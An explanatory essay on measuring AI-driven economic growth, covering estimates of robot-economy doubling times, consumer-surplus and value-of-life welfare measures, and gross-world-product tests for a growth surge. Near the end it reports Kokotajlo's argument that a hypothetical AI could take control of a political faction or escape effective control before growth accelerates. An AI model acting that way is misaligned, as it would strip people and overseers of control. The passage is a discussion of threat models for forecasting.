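*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Binder, applies this method to a US economy in which machines do all the work but each industry otherwise keeps its present methods. The tables cover 398 sectors in 2017, but BEA reports capital for only about 70 industries, so related sectors share the same ratio of capital to output. Binder also added $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, bringing the total capital stock to about $34 trillion.

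Two extra sectors replace human labour. One makes robot bodies, which cost about $30,000 each and do the work of about four full-time employees. The other runs data centres. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and provides enough computing to replace the thinking of about 130 workers. The 130-worker figure is based on Carlsmith's central estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and the plausible range around that estimate spans four orders of magnitude.

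The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds each complication. In the "emergency" column, plants run around the clock except for realistic maintenance breaks. In the last column, they never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between these two.

| Doubling time, in years | Plants run as they do now | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
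| With the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| With construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| With some output going to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Before consumption, the economy would therefore double in between nine months and 1.2 years. That is far faster than today's world economy doubles, but much slower than some of the forecasts that prompted this discussion. Doubling every two weeks requires a growth rate of 18 a year, while the most favourable case in the table reaches only 1.38.

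The fastest-growing mixture looks very different from today's economy. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Binder warns against taking these shares literally, because they use current prices.

Robots could pay for themselves much faster than the economy could double. At $30 an hour, a robot that works nearly every hour of the year does $260,000 worth of work, so it repays its $30,000 cost in about six weeks. If the whole economy earned such returns and reinvested them, it would double every month. But the six-week figure values the robot's work at a human wage, which would not last once robots were plentiful. Building more robots also takes steel, factories and power stations, and most of the doubling time is the time needed to reproduce those.

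Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), estimating that fully automated robot factories using current physical technology could replicate themselves about once a year. They also argued that much smaller machines might eventually do so in days or weeks, but that forecast depends on technology that Binder deliberately left out of the calculation.

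### How sturdy is the one-year figure?

As a check, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 OECD countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, the doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany and average 1.3. Ireland's economy appears to double in 0.6 years because multinational companies report profits there that their Irish factories and equipment did not produce. Leaving prices out of the formula doesn't correct for output that the tables assign to the wrong country. The United Kingdom's capital data also appear faulty. Binder couldn't find reliable figures for China, which matters because its manufacturing industry is so large.

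The number of sectors in the data has a moderate effect on the growth rate. For the United States, the rate is 0.54 a year with the 45 sectors in the OECD data and 0.61 with 398 sectors. Binder attributes the difference to averaging fast-growing and slow-growing industries together.

The cost of automation has a larger effect. In Binder's earlier tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate at emergency staffing from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Growth is still explosive, but the change is significant, although Binder writes in his August article that it would not be. The uncertainty about brain-equivalent computing is also much wider than a factor of ten.

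Delays matter because capital under construction produces nothing. If the machines in the small example took three months to enter service, the growth rate g would have to satisfy

g × e^(0.25g) = 1.33

which gives 1.03, and a doubling time of eight months instead of six. A one-year delay would bring the doubling time to about a year. The penalty gets worse as growth speeds up, since the economy could have grown more in the meantime.

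The main estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average wait for structures were two years, the growth rate at emergency staffing would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even with no wait for equipment.

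Ore supply is unlikely to slow growth much. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much mining capital per tonne. But copper mining is a small part of the economy, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron remains plentiful.

Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. An economy running entirely on solar power, with four hours of battery storage at the costs projected for 2030, would grow at 0.45 a year and double in about 1.5 years. One running on nuclear power would grow at 0.50 a year and double in about 1.4 years. These doubling times don't include construction delays.

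The main estimate allows for this only by doubling the capital that mining, oil and gas require, which reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.70. An electrified economy would therefore grow more slowly than the headline rates. Binder has also agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough and batteries can be expensive.

### How much people reinvest

Consumption lowers the growth rate more than any of these physical limits does in the main estimate. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* gives a simple rule for a version of the model in which owners consume part of their profits:

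growth rate = interest rate × share of profits reinvested

With a maximum growth rate of 0.59, the economy doubles every 1.2 years if owners reinvest everything, every 2.3 years if they reinvest half, and every six years if they reinvest a fifth. In Binder's own estimates with consumption, which use a model where people weigh spending now against having more later, the economy grows at a little over half the maximum rate.

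For growth to fall to about 3%, owners would have to reinvest only 5% of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. This is somewhat plausible, since Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most of the rest replaces old capital. Binder replies that Americans invest so little in extra factories today because there would be nobody to staff them, and that robots would remove that constraint.

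He also expects competition to force people to reinvest. Suppose two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much after two years. This is a good reason to expect rivals to invest heavily, but it is an argument about politics and preferences that can't be tested with the tables.

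In the introduction to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculation gives a maximum for one set of production methods and assumes full automation from the start. The calculation does undermine the claim that factories and raw materials alone would limit an automated economy to growth of a few percent a year.

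If automation left people one task in 20, Binder estimates that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could take over the remaining ones. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain for the same share of tasks, mainly because it doesn't account for freed workers moving to the tasks that are still scarce.

### Before the industries grow in step

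Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at the maximum rate. Binder therefore modelled the transition, using a simplified table of 71 sectors and a planner who decides where to invest. He considers electricity generation probably the best single proxy for the size of the economy. In the model, it doubles in about four years and then again in another two.

| Electricity and other utilities, compared with the start | Plants run as they do now | Emergency staffing |
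|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times as much | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times as much | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These results assume that consumption stays at today's level and that new capital starts working immediately. With delays and more realistic investment, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years. Later doublings come faster as the economy approaches its fastest-growing mixture.

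However, machinery and metal production double within months, so the choice of index matters again during the transition. Suppose the economy doubles in size at today's prices while machinery rises from 1.1% to 17.1% of output. Machinery output has then grown 31-fold, and everything else about 1.7-fold. If we value the same quantities at prices where machines cost three times as much relative to other goods as they do today, total output grows 2.6-fold. If machines cost a tenth as much, it grows 1.7-fold.

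Either price change is possible. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery at first, and goods to become very cheap later, once machines make everything. The price-free growth rate describes the economy only after the early boom, when output may already have grown several-fold.

A market economy also may not settle into balanced growth. Binder's planner can look ahead and choose the most useful investments. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, describes a version of von Neumann's model in which goods are traded at the end of each period and the earnings of each process pay for its inputs in the next. Peskin suggests simulating this model to see whether the economy reaches balanced growth or shows cycles or chaos.

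Broad industry categories could hide bottlenecks. Suppose advanced chips are a small part of the electronics industry and their output takes four years to double, while the rest of the industry doubles every year. The industry as a whole appears to grow fast enough, but if every robot needs one advanced chip, the number of robots can't keep doubling every year.

Some readers of Binder's series think chip production could be this kind of bottleneck. Binder is sceptical, because chips make up a small part of the capital a self-reproducing economy needs, and he thinks factories could quickly raise output of less advanced chips. But he hasn't studied the question in detail and accepts that his model could miss a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

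### When the recipes change

The growth rate is calculated for a fixed set of production methods, which an economy full of AI researchers would probably not keep for long. Companies designed the 2017 methods around human workers. When Binder lets industries drop offices, use cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, and borrow older methods, his central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

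The older methods help because they used more labour and less capital. Binder calculates that the free-labour growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. Americans became much richer over that period, largely because each worker had more and better machines. This raised output per person, but the economy also needed more capital for each unit of output. The von Neumann growth rate measures how fast capital can reproduce itself, so it can fall while living standards rise.

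New goods cause a different problem, because von Neumann's calculation needs the same list of goods at the start and the end. If factories replace one kind of robot with another that works twice as fast, comparing the two requires a quality adjustment. The formula can be used to calculate a new growth rate for the new methods, but not how much larger the economy became during the change.

Trammell's calculation of how fast robots could reproduce avoids this by treating all output as interchangeable with robots. Binder's tables show more realistically what it takes to build things, but every change in methods requires a new table, and the official ones take years to produce.

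### Why Binder doesn't convert the result into GDP

Binder argues that the prices needed for the conversion would collapse in an industrial explosion, because goods become exponentially cheaper when machines produce everything, including more machines. He also thinks physical output is the better measure of what is at stake, since military power, jobs and material abundance depend on how much gets built.

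The conversion would be easy for an economy that has already reached balanced growth. Relative prices stay constant on von Neumann's path, and if every quantity doubles in a year, real GDP doubles too. The conversion is harder in the early years, when industries grow at different speeds, and when the economy includes new products or things that machines can't reproduce, such as land in central London or a haircut from a human barber.

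If the machine economy doubled every year while people spent 90% of their money on things whose quantity never changes, real GDP would double only every ten years. We can't calculate that spending share from Binder's tables, because it depends on what people want once manufactured goods are plentiful.

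## Measuring the gain to people instead of output

Binder's growth rate measures how fast machines could multiply, but not how much better off people would be. Economists can estimate that from people's choices in two ways. One starts from the money people would accept to go without a product, and the other from what they pay to reduce their risk of death.

### The missing mobile phone

Mobile phone service started in the United States in 1983, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics left it out of the consumer price index until 1998, when about 55 million Americans had mobile phones. In *Cellular Telephone, New Products, and the CPI*, Hausman (1999) used this case to show how leaving out a new product biases a price index.

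A price index compares prices in two periods, but a new product has no price in the earlier one. In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed using a **virtual price**, or reservation price, which is just high enough that nobody would buy any. At that price, people are in the same position as if the product didn't exist. The launch then counts as a fall from the virtual price to the actual one.

To estimate the virtual price, one has to know how purchases respond to price. Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, suggests a cautious shortcut that treats demand as a straight line. If p is the price, q the quantity, and e the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, then

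virtual price = p × (1 + 1/e)

consumer surplus = pq / 2e

**Consumer surplus** is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they actually pay. According to NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward* (1997), Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on mobile service in 1996, and Hausman conservatively estimated their surplus at about the same amount. The formula gives that answer if e is 0.5, which makes the virtual price three times the actual price.

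The BLS recorded telecommunications prices rising by about 1.1% a year between 1988 and 1997. Hausman calculates that they fell by about 0.8% a year, so deflating telecommunications spending with the official index would have understated its real growth by 1.9 percentage points a year.

Adding mobile service to the price index sooner would have solved only part of the problem. The index would still have left out the gain from the launch itself. When BLS added mobile service, the index didn't move, because the price was the same as in the previous month. Hausman's *New Products and Price Indices* finds that the 15-year delay made BLS miss about half of the fall in mobile prices, and that a five-year delay would have made it miss a quarter.

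Estimates of that gain depend on how much people would buy at prices nobody has observed. If e is 2 at today's price, the straight line gives a surplus equal to a quarter of spending. If e stays at 2 at all higher prices, the surplus equals all of spending, which is four times as much.

### Paying people to give up Facebook

Hausman's method needs a market price, which free products don't have. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how much money people would want in return for giving up a product. The B stands for "benefits".

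Let m be the payment that would leave people exactly as well off without the free product as they are with it. Adding m to GDP gives what they call total income, and

GDP-B growth factor = (growth factor of GDP + m) / (growth factor of prices)

To estimate m for Facebook, they offered 2,885 American users money to stay off it for a month. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from 12 amounts between $1 and $1,000, and could accept or refuse. Participants had a reason to answer truthfully because the researchers carried out the choices of one person in every 200 and checked online that those who had accepted stayed off Facebook.

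The median user wanted $42.17 a month to give up Facebook, or $506 a year. Across 202 million US users, that comes to $102 billion, which raises total income in 2017 from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. Facebook didn't exist in 2003, so the whole amount counts as growth since then. Real growth over the 14 years rises from 28.8% to 29.5%, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

A second calculation, which uses a reservation price as Hausman's does, gives 0.11 points a year and a total gain of $231 billion. To estimate that price, the researchers dropped the responses to the lowest and highest offers. Keeping those responses would have raised the estimated gain to $1,013 billion.

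GDP and consumer surplus can also move in opposite directions. Suppose people used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and now buy a $300 phone with an equally good camera. If statisticians treat the new phone as no better than the old one, GDP falls by $200 a person, while each person is $200 better off. In a Dutch laboratory, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 213 students how much money they would want to give up their phone cameras for a month. They put signed tape over the lenses of some who agreed. The median answer was about €68, although such cameras cost $20 to $35 to make.

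### Generative AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 3,400 American users whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month in return for a payment of between $1 and $500. The researchers multiplied the average valuation by the number of users and by 12 months to get the yearly surplus. The table adds the total based on the median valuation, which they used for Facebook, and the doubling time implied by the change between the surveys, which were eight months apart.

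| | July 2025 | March 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valuation, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 | 23 months |
| Median valuation, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 | 5 months |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million | 36 months |
| Yearly surplus, using the average | $116 billion | $172 billion | 14 months |
| Yearly surplus, using the median | $4 billion | $16 billion | 4 months |

The average is the right figure for calculating a total, because total surplus is the average times the number of people. But a small group of enthusiasts accounts for most of the average. Of those offered $500, 12% refused, and the researchers capped valuations at that amount. If those people would also have refused $1,000, raising the cap to $1,000 would add $60 to the monthly average and $83 billion to the yearly total. The median barely depends on the cap, but it describes a typical user rather than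 the whole population.

The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody had to give up anything, but that doesn't necessarily inflate the answers. In a 13-country study of Facebook that Brynjolfsson (2025) presents in *GDP-B*, people asked for more money when the offers were real.

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier but only 6% more than in March, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The number of users was still growing, but the average valuation had fallen slightly. Korinek and McKelvey's real AI GDP grew about 27-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The periods differ, and their measure includes AI that businesses use, but the contrast still supports the objection that much of the measured improvement in AI has made little difference to ordinary users.

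The surplus is large compared with sales. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a forecast of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. In an earlier article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, against about $7 billion of US revenue. The surplus is still small compared with the economy. Its $67 billion rise in the year to July 2026 is about 0.2% of US GDP.

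Part of that surplus may already be in GDP, because nearly half of the respondents use AI for work. If a freelance translator would want $500 to give up a chatbot because it brings in $500 of extra work, GDP already includes the $500, and adding the surplus would count it twice.

### Why the surpluses are hard to add up

*Accounting for free goods in GDP* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2025) objects that GDP-B adds the benefits of a few chosen products and ignores changes in all the others, some of which people may now value less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that GDP already records the fall in sales when a free product replaces a paid one. That is true of text messages, which WhatsApp largely replaced. But if chatbots make people value free web search less, neither GDP nor the surplus from chatbots includes that loss.

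One remedy is to estimate what every good is worth to people. Brynjolfsson's team has surveyed about 30,000 Americans on hundreds of items, from bananas to running water. In preliminary results, 24 categories of digital products are together worth $900 a month to the average person, about 18% of average income. This total adjusts for overlap between products in the same category, such as two map apps, but not for overlap between categories.

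The overlap can distort the sum in either direction. Someone with two messaging apps might give up either one for $5 but want $50 to lose both, so adding the separate answers gives $10, which is too little. Someone who uses a phone only to go online might want $100 to give up the phone and $100 to give up mobile internet. The sum is $200, which is too much, because they would also accept $100 to lose both.

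People also make choices they regret. Brynjolfsson cites research attributing 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control, so the amount of money people would want for giving it up may overstate how much it benefits them.

Even a perfect survey couldn't value all goods together, because someone who gave up everything would die, and no payment would make up for that. But people regularly accept money for small risks of death.

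### From the price of risk to the value of a life

Nathan Rothschild was the richest person in the world in the 1830s, and died at 58 of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes this example from Trammell and Jones's paper on living standards. Any measure based on purchases has trouble valuing a product like antibiotics, which Rothschild would have bought at almost any price but couldn't. Trammell and Jones instead ask how much people value being alive, whatever makes their lives good.

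Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that causes one additional death per 10,000 workers each year. Together, 10,000 of them receive $10 million for one additional expected death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. The growth of lifetime utility then follows in four steps.

1. Let W be lifetime utility, meaning all the utility a person expects from the rest of life, with later years discounted and death counted as zero. A one-in-10,000 risk of death costs the worker W/10,000.
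2. Let u′ be the marginal utility of money, the extra utility from one more dollar. The $1,000 is worth 1,000u′. The worker is just willing to take the job if the two are equal, which means W = $10 million × u′. In general, VSL = W/u′, so W = VSL × u′.
3. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Lifetime utility therefore grows at the growth rate of the VSL plus the growth rate of u′.
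4. Nobody can observe u′, but interest rates reveal how it changes. At an interest rate i, a saver gives up a dollar now for 1 + i dollars next year. People also prefer enjoyment now to enjoyment later, at a rate of time preference ρ. They adjust their saving until a dollar is equally useful either way, so u′ must grow at the rate ρ − i. If i is 5% and ρ is 1%, people expect an extra dollar to be worth about 4% less to them each year.

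Putting these together gives

growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − i

People might die before they can spend their savings, which makes saving less attractive. Trammell and Jones assume that savers can buy annuities that compensate survivors exactly for this risk. Without annuities, estimated growth would be about one percentage point a year higher.

The formula needs no deflator, because general inflation raises VSL growth and the interest rate equally. It therefore avoids the problems with new goods and quality adjustment that affect real GDP. In one estimate for 1940–2024, the VSL grew by 6.0% a year and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. After subtracting inflation, the figures are 2.2% and 0.9%. With ρ at 1%, the nominal and inflation-adjusted figures both give growth of 2.3% a year.

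It also gives utility the true zero that a doubling time needs. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell explains that ordinary saving and investment choices can't provide one. If someone's utility rises from 10 to 20, it has doubled. If we add 100 to both numbers, it rises only from 110 to 120, yet the person would make the same financial choices. But when people decide whether to risk death, they compare life with death, which the formula sets at zero. A doubling of W then means that a person would be indifferent between the old life for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of the new life and a 50% chance of death.

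### Has life become five times as good?

By this measure, Trammell and Jones find that US lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, doubling about every 36 years. Conventional calculations find that it about doubled over the whole period. They calculate utility from real consumption using a fixed function in which extra spending adds less and less utility, so they leave out the possibility that new goods make money more useful.

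The fivefold figure assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income. A second version gives almost sevenfold. It combines estimates by the economists Costa and Kahn for 1940 to 1980, which come from wages in risky jobs, with the VSL of $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2024.

| Period | VSL growth per year | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility per year |
|---|---|---|---|
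| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |

In this version, Americans' lifetime utility rose to almost nine times its starting level in the 40 years before 1980, then fell by about a fifth over the next 44. That is hard to believe, and a more likely explanation is that the two VSL sources don't match. Costa and Kahn studied men aged 18 to 30, while the department's figure doesn't distinguish people by age or sex. Trammell worries that little can be learned from joining them.

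Trammell thinks at least one of five things must be true of the years up to 1980. Life may have improved much faster than people think. The VSL may have grown more slowly than Costa and Kahn estimate. People may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven. They may have changed their minds about how dangerous certain jobs are. Or the marginal utility of money may have fallen faster than savers expected. He takes the result as a little evidence for each.

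### Why the interest rate matters so much

These estimates use the interest rate on short-term US government debt (Treasury bills) plus one percentage point. Trammell and Jones add the percentage point because investors accept a low return on Treasury bills in exchange for their convenience. The table uses the version in which the VSL follows income.

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) | Doubling time |
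|---|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 | 24 years |
| Plus 1 point (baseline) | 5.1 | 36 years |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 | 74 years |
| Plus 3 points | 1.0 | No growth |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 | Halves in about 64 years |

Each extra percentage point on the rate lowers growth by one point in each of 84 years, which compounds to a reduction by a factor of e^0.84, or 2.3. With a rate four points above the Treasury bill rate (three above the baseline), lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940.

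The result is so sensitive because it is a small difference between large numbers. In the sevenfold version, VSL growth of 6.0% and an interest rate of 4.7% nearly cancel. An error of one percentage point in either would be modest, but it would change the 2.3% result by almost half.

Economists also disagree about which interest rate applies to ordinary savers. Shares have returned much more than Treasury bills, and so large a gap is hard to explain by risk alone using standard models. Trammell and Jones report that some ways of allowing for risk make measured utility growth negative, and they were still working on the problem in March 2026.

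The result also depends on the assumed link between income and the VSL. Lifetime utility is 21 times its 1940 level if the VSL rises by 1.3% for every 1% rise in income, but it has barely grown if the VSL rises by 0.7%. The evidence for a gain much larger than a doubling is therefore weak, although the method shows how much the conventional estimate depends on assuming that utility from a given level of consumption never changes.

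### If AI raised interest rates

Suppose AI pushed the interest rate to 30%, because investment became very profitable and people expected to be much richer soon. With ρ at 1%, the marginal utility of money would have to fall by 29% a year. Lifetime utility would grow only if the VSL grew faster than 29% a year.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) might well rise quickly, because as an extra dollar becomes less useful, people will give up more dollars for the same reduction in risk. If the VSL grew by 35% a year, lifetime utility would grow by 6%. But if researchers measured VSL growth as 25%, they would conclude that lifetime utility was falling by 4% a year. If they used last year's VSL, lifetime utility would appear to fall by a quarter in one year. Costa and Kahn's VSL estimates are ten years apart because they come from censuses.

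A boom that nobody expected would cause the opposite error. The interest rate reflects only the fall in marginal utility that savers foresee. If AI suddenly made an extra dollar half as useful to people but left their lives no better, the VSL would double. The previous year's interest rate would not reflect the change, so the formula would wrongly show lifetime utility doubling. Trammell argues that such errors should average out if savers are right on average, but that is little help when measuring one unusual decade.

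Even perfect data probably wouldn't show lifetime utility doubling every month for long. At a 1% rate of time preference, extending someone's remaining life from 40 years to 80 raises lifetime utility by about two-thirds if each year stays equally good. Extending it forever would triple lifetime utility. Doubling every month for a year would multiply it by 4,096, so even with endless life, each year would have to become more than 1,300 times as good. New goods might improve life a great deal, but nothing in the US estimates comes close to that pace.

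### Production that reaches nobody

A fleet of robots could mine asteroids, use all the metal to build more robots, and double every month. If nobody ever receives anything from the fleet or expects to, it has no effect on lifetime utility, however large it grows. It also adds nothing to the consumer surplus in GDP-B, though the GDP part of that measure could still include the robots if they had an owner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they focus on household consumption and the resulting welfare gains rather than on production.

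The two measures would start to reflect the robots at different times. Lifetime utility includes the future, so it would rise as soon as people expected the fleet to improve their lives, perhaps years before they received anything from it. A survey about giving up a product for a month would show no gain until people were using the product.

This exclusion is useful to anyone who wants to know whether life is improving, since a tiny quantity of antibiotics can matter more than a large quantity of steel. It is a serious gap for Binder's concerns, such as military power. A country could build an enormous automated arms industry while its citizens lived as before, and the amounts they would pay for consumer products and the wages they wanted for risky work need not change.

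## Other indicators and tests for a growth surge

Lifetime utility would not reveal a robot economy that multiplied in size without benefiting anyone. To tell whether such a surge has begun, forecasters have to look at output or a proxy for it. Two well-known tests use gross world product (GWP).

### Doubling in four years, or growing by 30%

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a test for whether AI is transforming the world gradually or suddenly. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the change counts as slow if world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Christiano expects a slow change because he thinks people will build weaker AI systems before very powerful ones, and the weaker systems should speed up growth a lot. In a later debate, he put the chance of the opposite order at about 30%.

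Davidson (2021) uses a simpler threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calling growth explosive if GWP rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used a range of 20–30% a year to define transformative AI.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy, 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| Four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
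| Cotra's range | 20–30% | 2.6–3.8 years |
| Davidson's threshold | 30% | 2.6 years |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

Annual GWP estimates are enough for Davidson's test. Christiano's needs quarterly or monthly figures because its intervals can start on any date. Christiano's test is resolved as soon as output completes a four-year doubling, if that happens first, and otherwise only after output has doubled in a single year.

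Both tests also need an agreed index. In the earlier example, where AI services double every month and account for 1% of spending, output grows 42-fold in a year at the starting prices, which passes both thresholds, but only about 9% with monthly chaining, which reaches neither.

A smooth acceleration would easily pass Christiano's test. On Roodman's fitted curve, about five and a half years separate the end of the four-year doubling from the start of the one-year doubling. Hanson's 2004 sketch, in which growth climbs from 8% in 2042 to 500% in 2046, would narrowly fail. If we interpolate between its growth rates, output rises only about 1.8-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts looked for historical cases in which output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 B.C. and probably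 another between 10,000 and 4000 B.C., though estimates of output that far back depend on rough guesses about population.

The economy could also fail the test even if AI improves gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect GWP until shortly before it dominates. One reply to that essay assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times human output. Total output also slightly more than doubled over the previous four years, so the economy just passes.

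The table extends this calculation to other growth rates, with human output growing by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | Growth in world output over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Which doubling comes first? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.1-fold | Four-year |
| 3-fold | 2.2-fold | Four-year |
| 4-fold | 1.7-fold | One-year |
| 10-fold | 1.3-fold | One-year |

The dividing line is growth of about 3.2-fold a year. Nominal AI GDP has been growing 2.4-fold a year and real AI GDP 27-fold, so the result would depend heavily on how one measures AI's contribution.

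Davidson's case for taking 30% growth seriously starts with the history of growth, which took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Until about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then families began to have fewer children as they got richer, which broke the feedback loop. AI that could replace people in production and research might restore it, because more output would pay for more AI.

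The experts Davidson cites were much more sceptical. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, they all thought it 90% likely that GDP per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. But they rated their own expertise at six out of ten, and the survey showed them growth data only for the twentieth century. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

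AI could change an economy drastically without reaching either threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. GDP then grows by 15% a year, which would double it in five years.

### Could the decisive events come first?

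Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that GWP may accelerate too late to serve as a warning. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI progress would cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and happen after different delays.

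To accelerate the world economy, AI may have to be cheaper than human workers in many jobs. Companies would also need years to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. By contrast, one very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to take control of a political faction. GWP might also fail to accelerate, even though the technology would allow it, because rival superpowers kept their best AI off the market.

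Kokotajlo cites the historical precedent of European powers, which by 1700 ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly following its trend since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy.

He also describes two ways the four-year test could mislead. Slow adoption might hold GWP growth at 3% through years of public alarm and obvious AI progress, after which growth might jump straight to 300% without a period at 30%. Or a government might requisition the country's computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI might soon escape effective control, yet be so expensive to run that the economy sped up only gradually.

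One reply is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a disaster, so some economic effect should come first. Kokotajlo answers that noticeably faster growth might require automating perhaps 30% of human tasks, and that AI able to do that many could probably also do the few that lead to disaster. But earlier effects too small to show up in GWP could still appear in AI companies' sales or market value, which Kokotajlo agrees would be a significantly better guide than GWP.

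The best reply is that his objection counts against using GWP as an early warning, but not against using it to measure growth. If someone predicts that the economy will double every month, the only way to test the prediction is to measure output, whatever happens beforehand.

Kokotajlo's recent forecasts depend on evidence from inside AI companies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. Much of their evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

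Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. GDP figures come out later, but governments can publish them without a company's permission.

### Single substitutes for output

Forecasters can also track one quantity that should rise as AI spreads. The first two rows of the table come from Korinek and McKelvey's accounts for the US AI sector.

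| Substitute | Recent growth | Doubling time | True zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill of AI data centres | 2.3-fold a year, 2023–2025 | 10 months | Yes |
| AI computing capacity | 3.1-fold a year, 2023–2025 | 7 months | Yes |
| AI workers, at a fixed number per chip | 3.1-fold a year, 2023–2025 | 7 months | Yes |
| METR's task lengths | 3.6-fold a year, 2019–2025 | 196 days | Yes |
| Epoch's capability index | 14 points a year since September 2024 | None | No |

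**Energy** use tracks how much heating, moving and computing an economy does, which is why Binder chose it as a proxy. AI has hardly affected total energy use so far. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, growth in primary energy consumption was fluctuating around its historical average in July 2026, while growth in electricity generation was slightly above its average.

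Energy use and output grow at different rates when efficiency changes. Between 2023 and 2025, the computing AI data centres did per dollar of electricity rose about 37% a year. A kilowatt-hour also counts the same whether it powers a hospital or an idle server.

**Computing capacity** is closer to what AI companies produce, but its effect on the economy depends on its share of spending. If it kept growing at its recent pace, it would add about 1.1 percentage points to annual economic growth with a 1% share of spending. It would need a share of about 61% to double the economy every year by itself.

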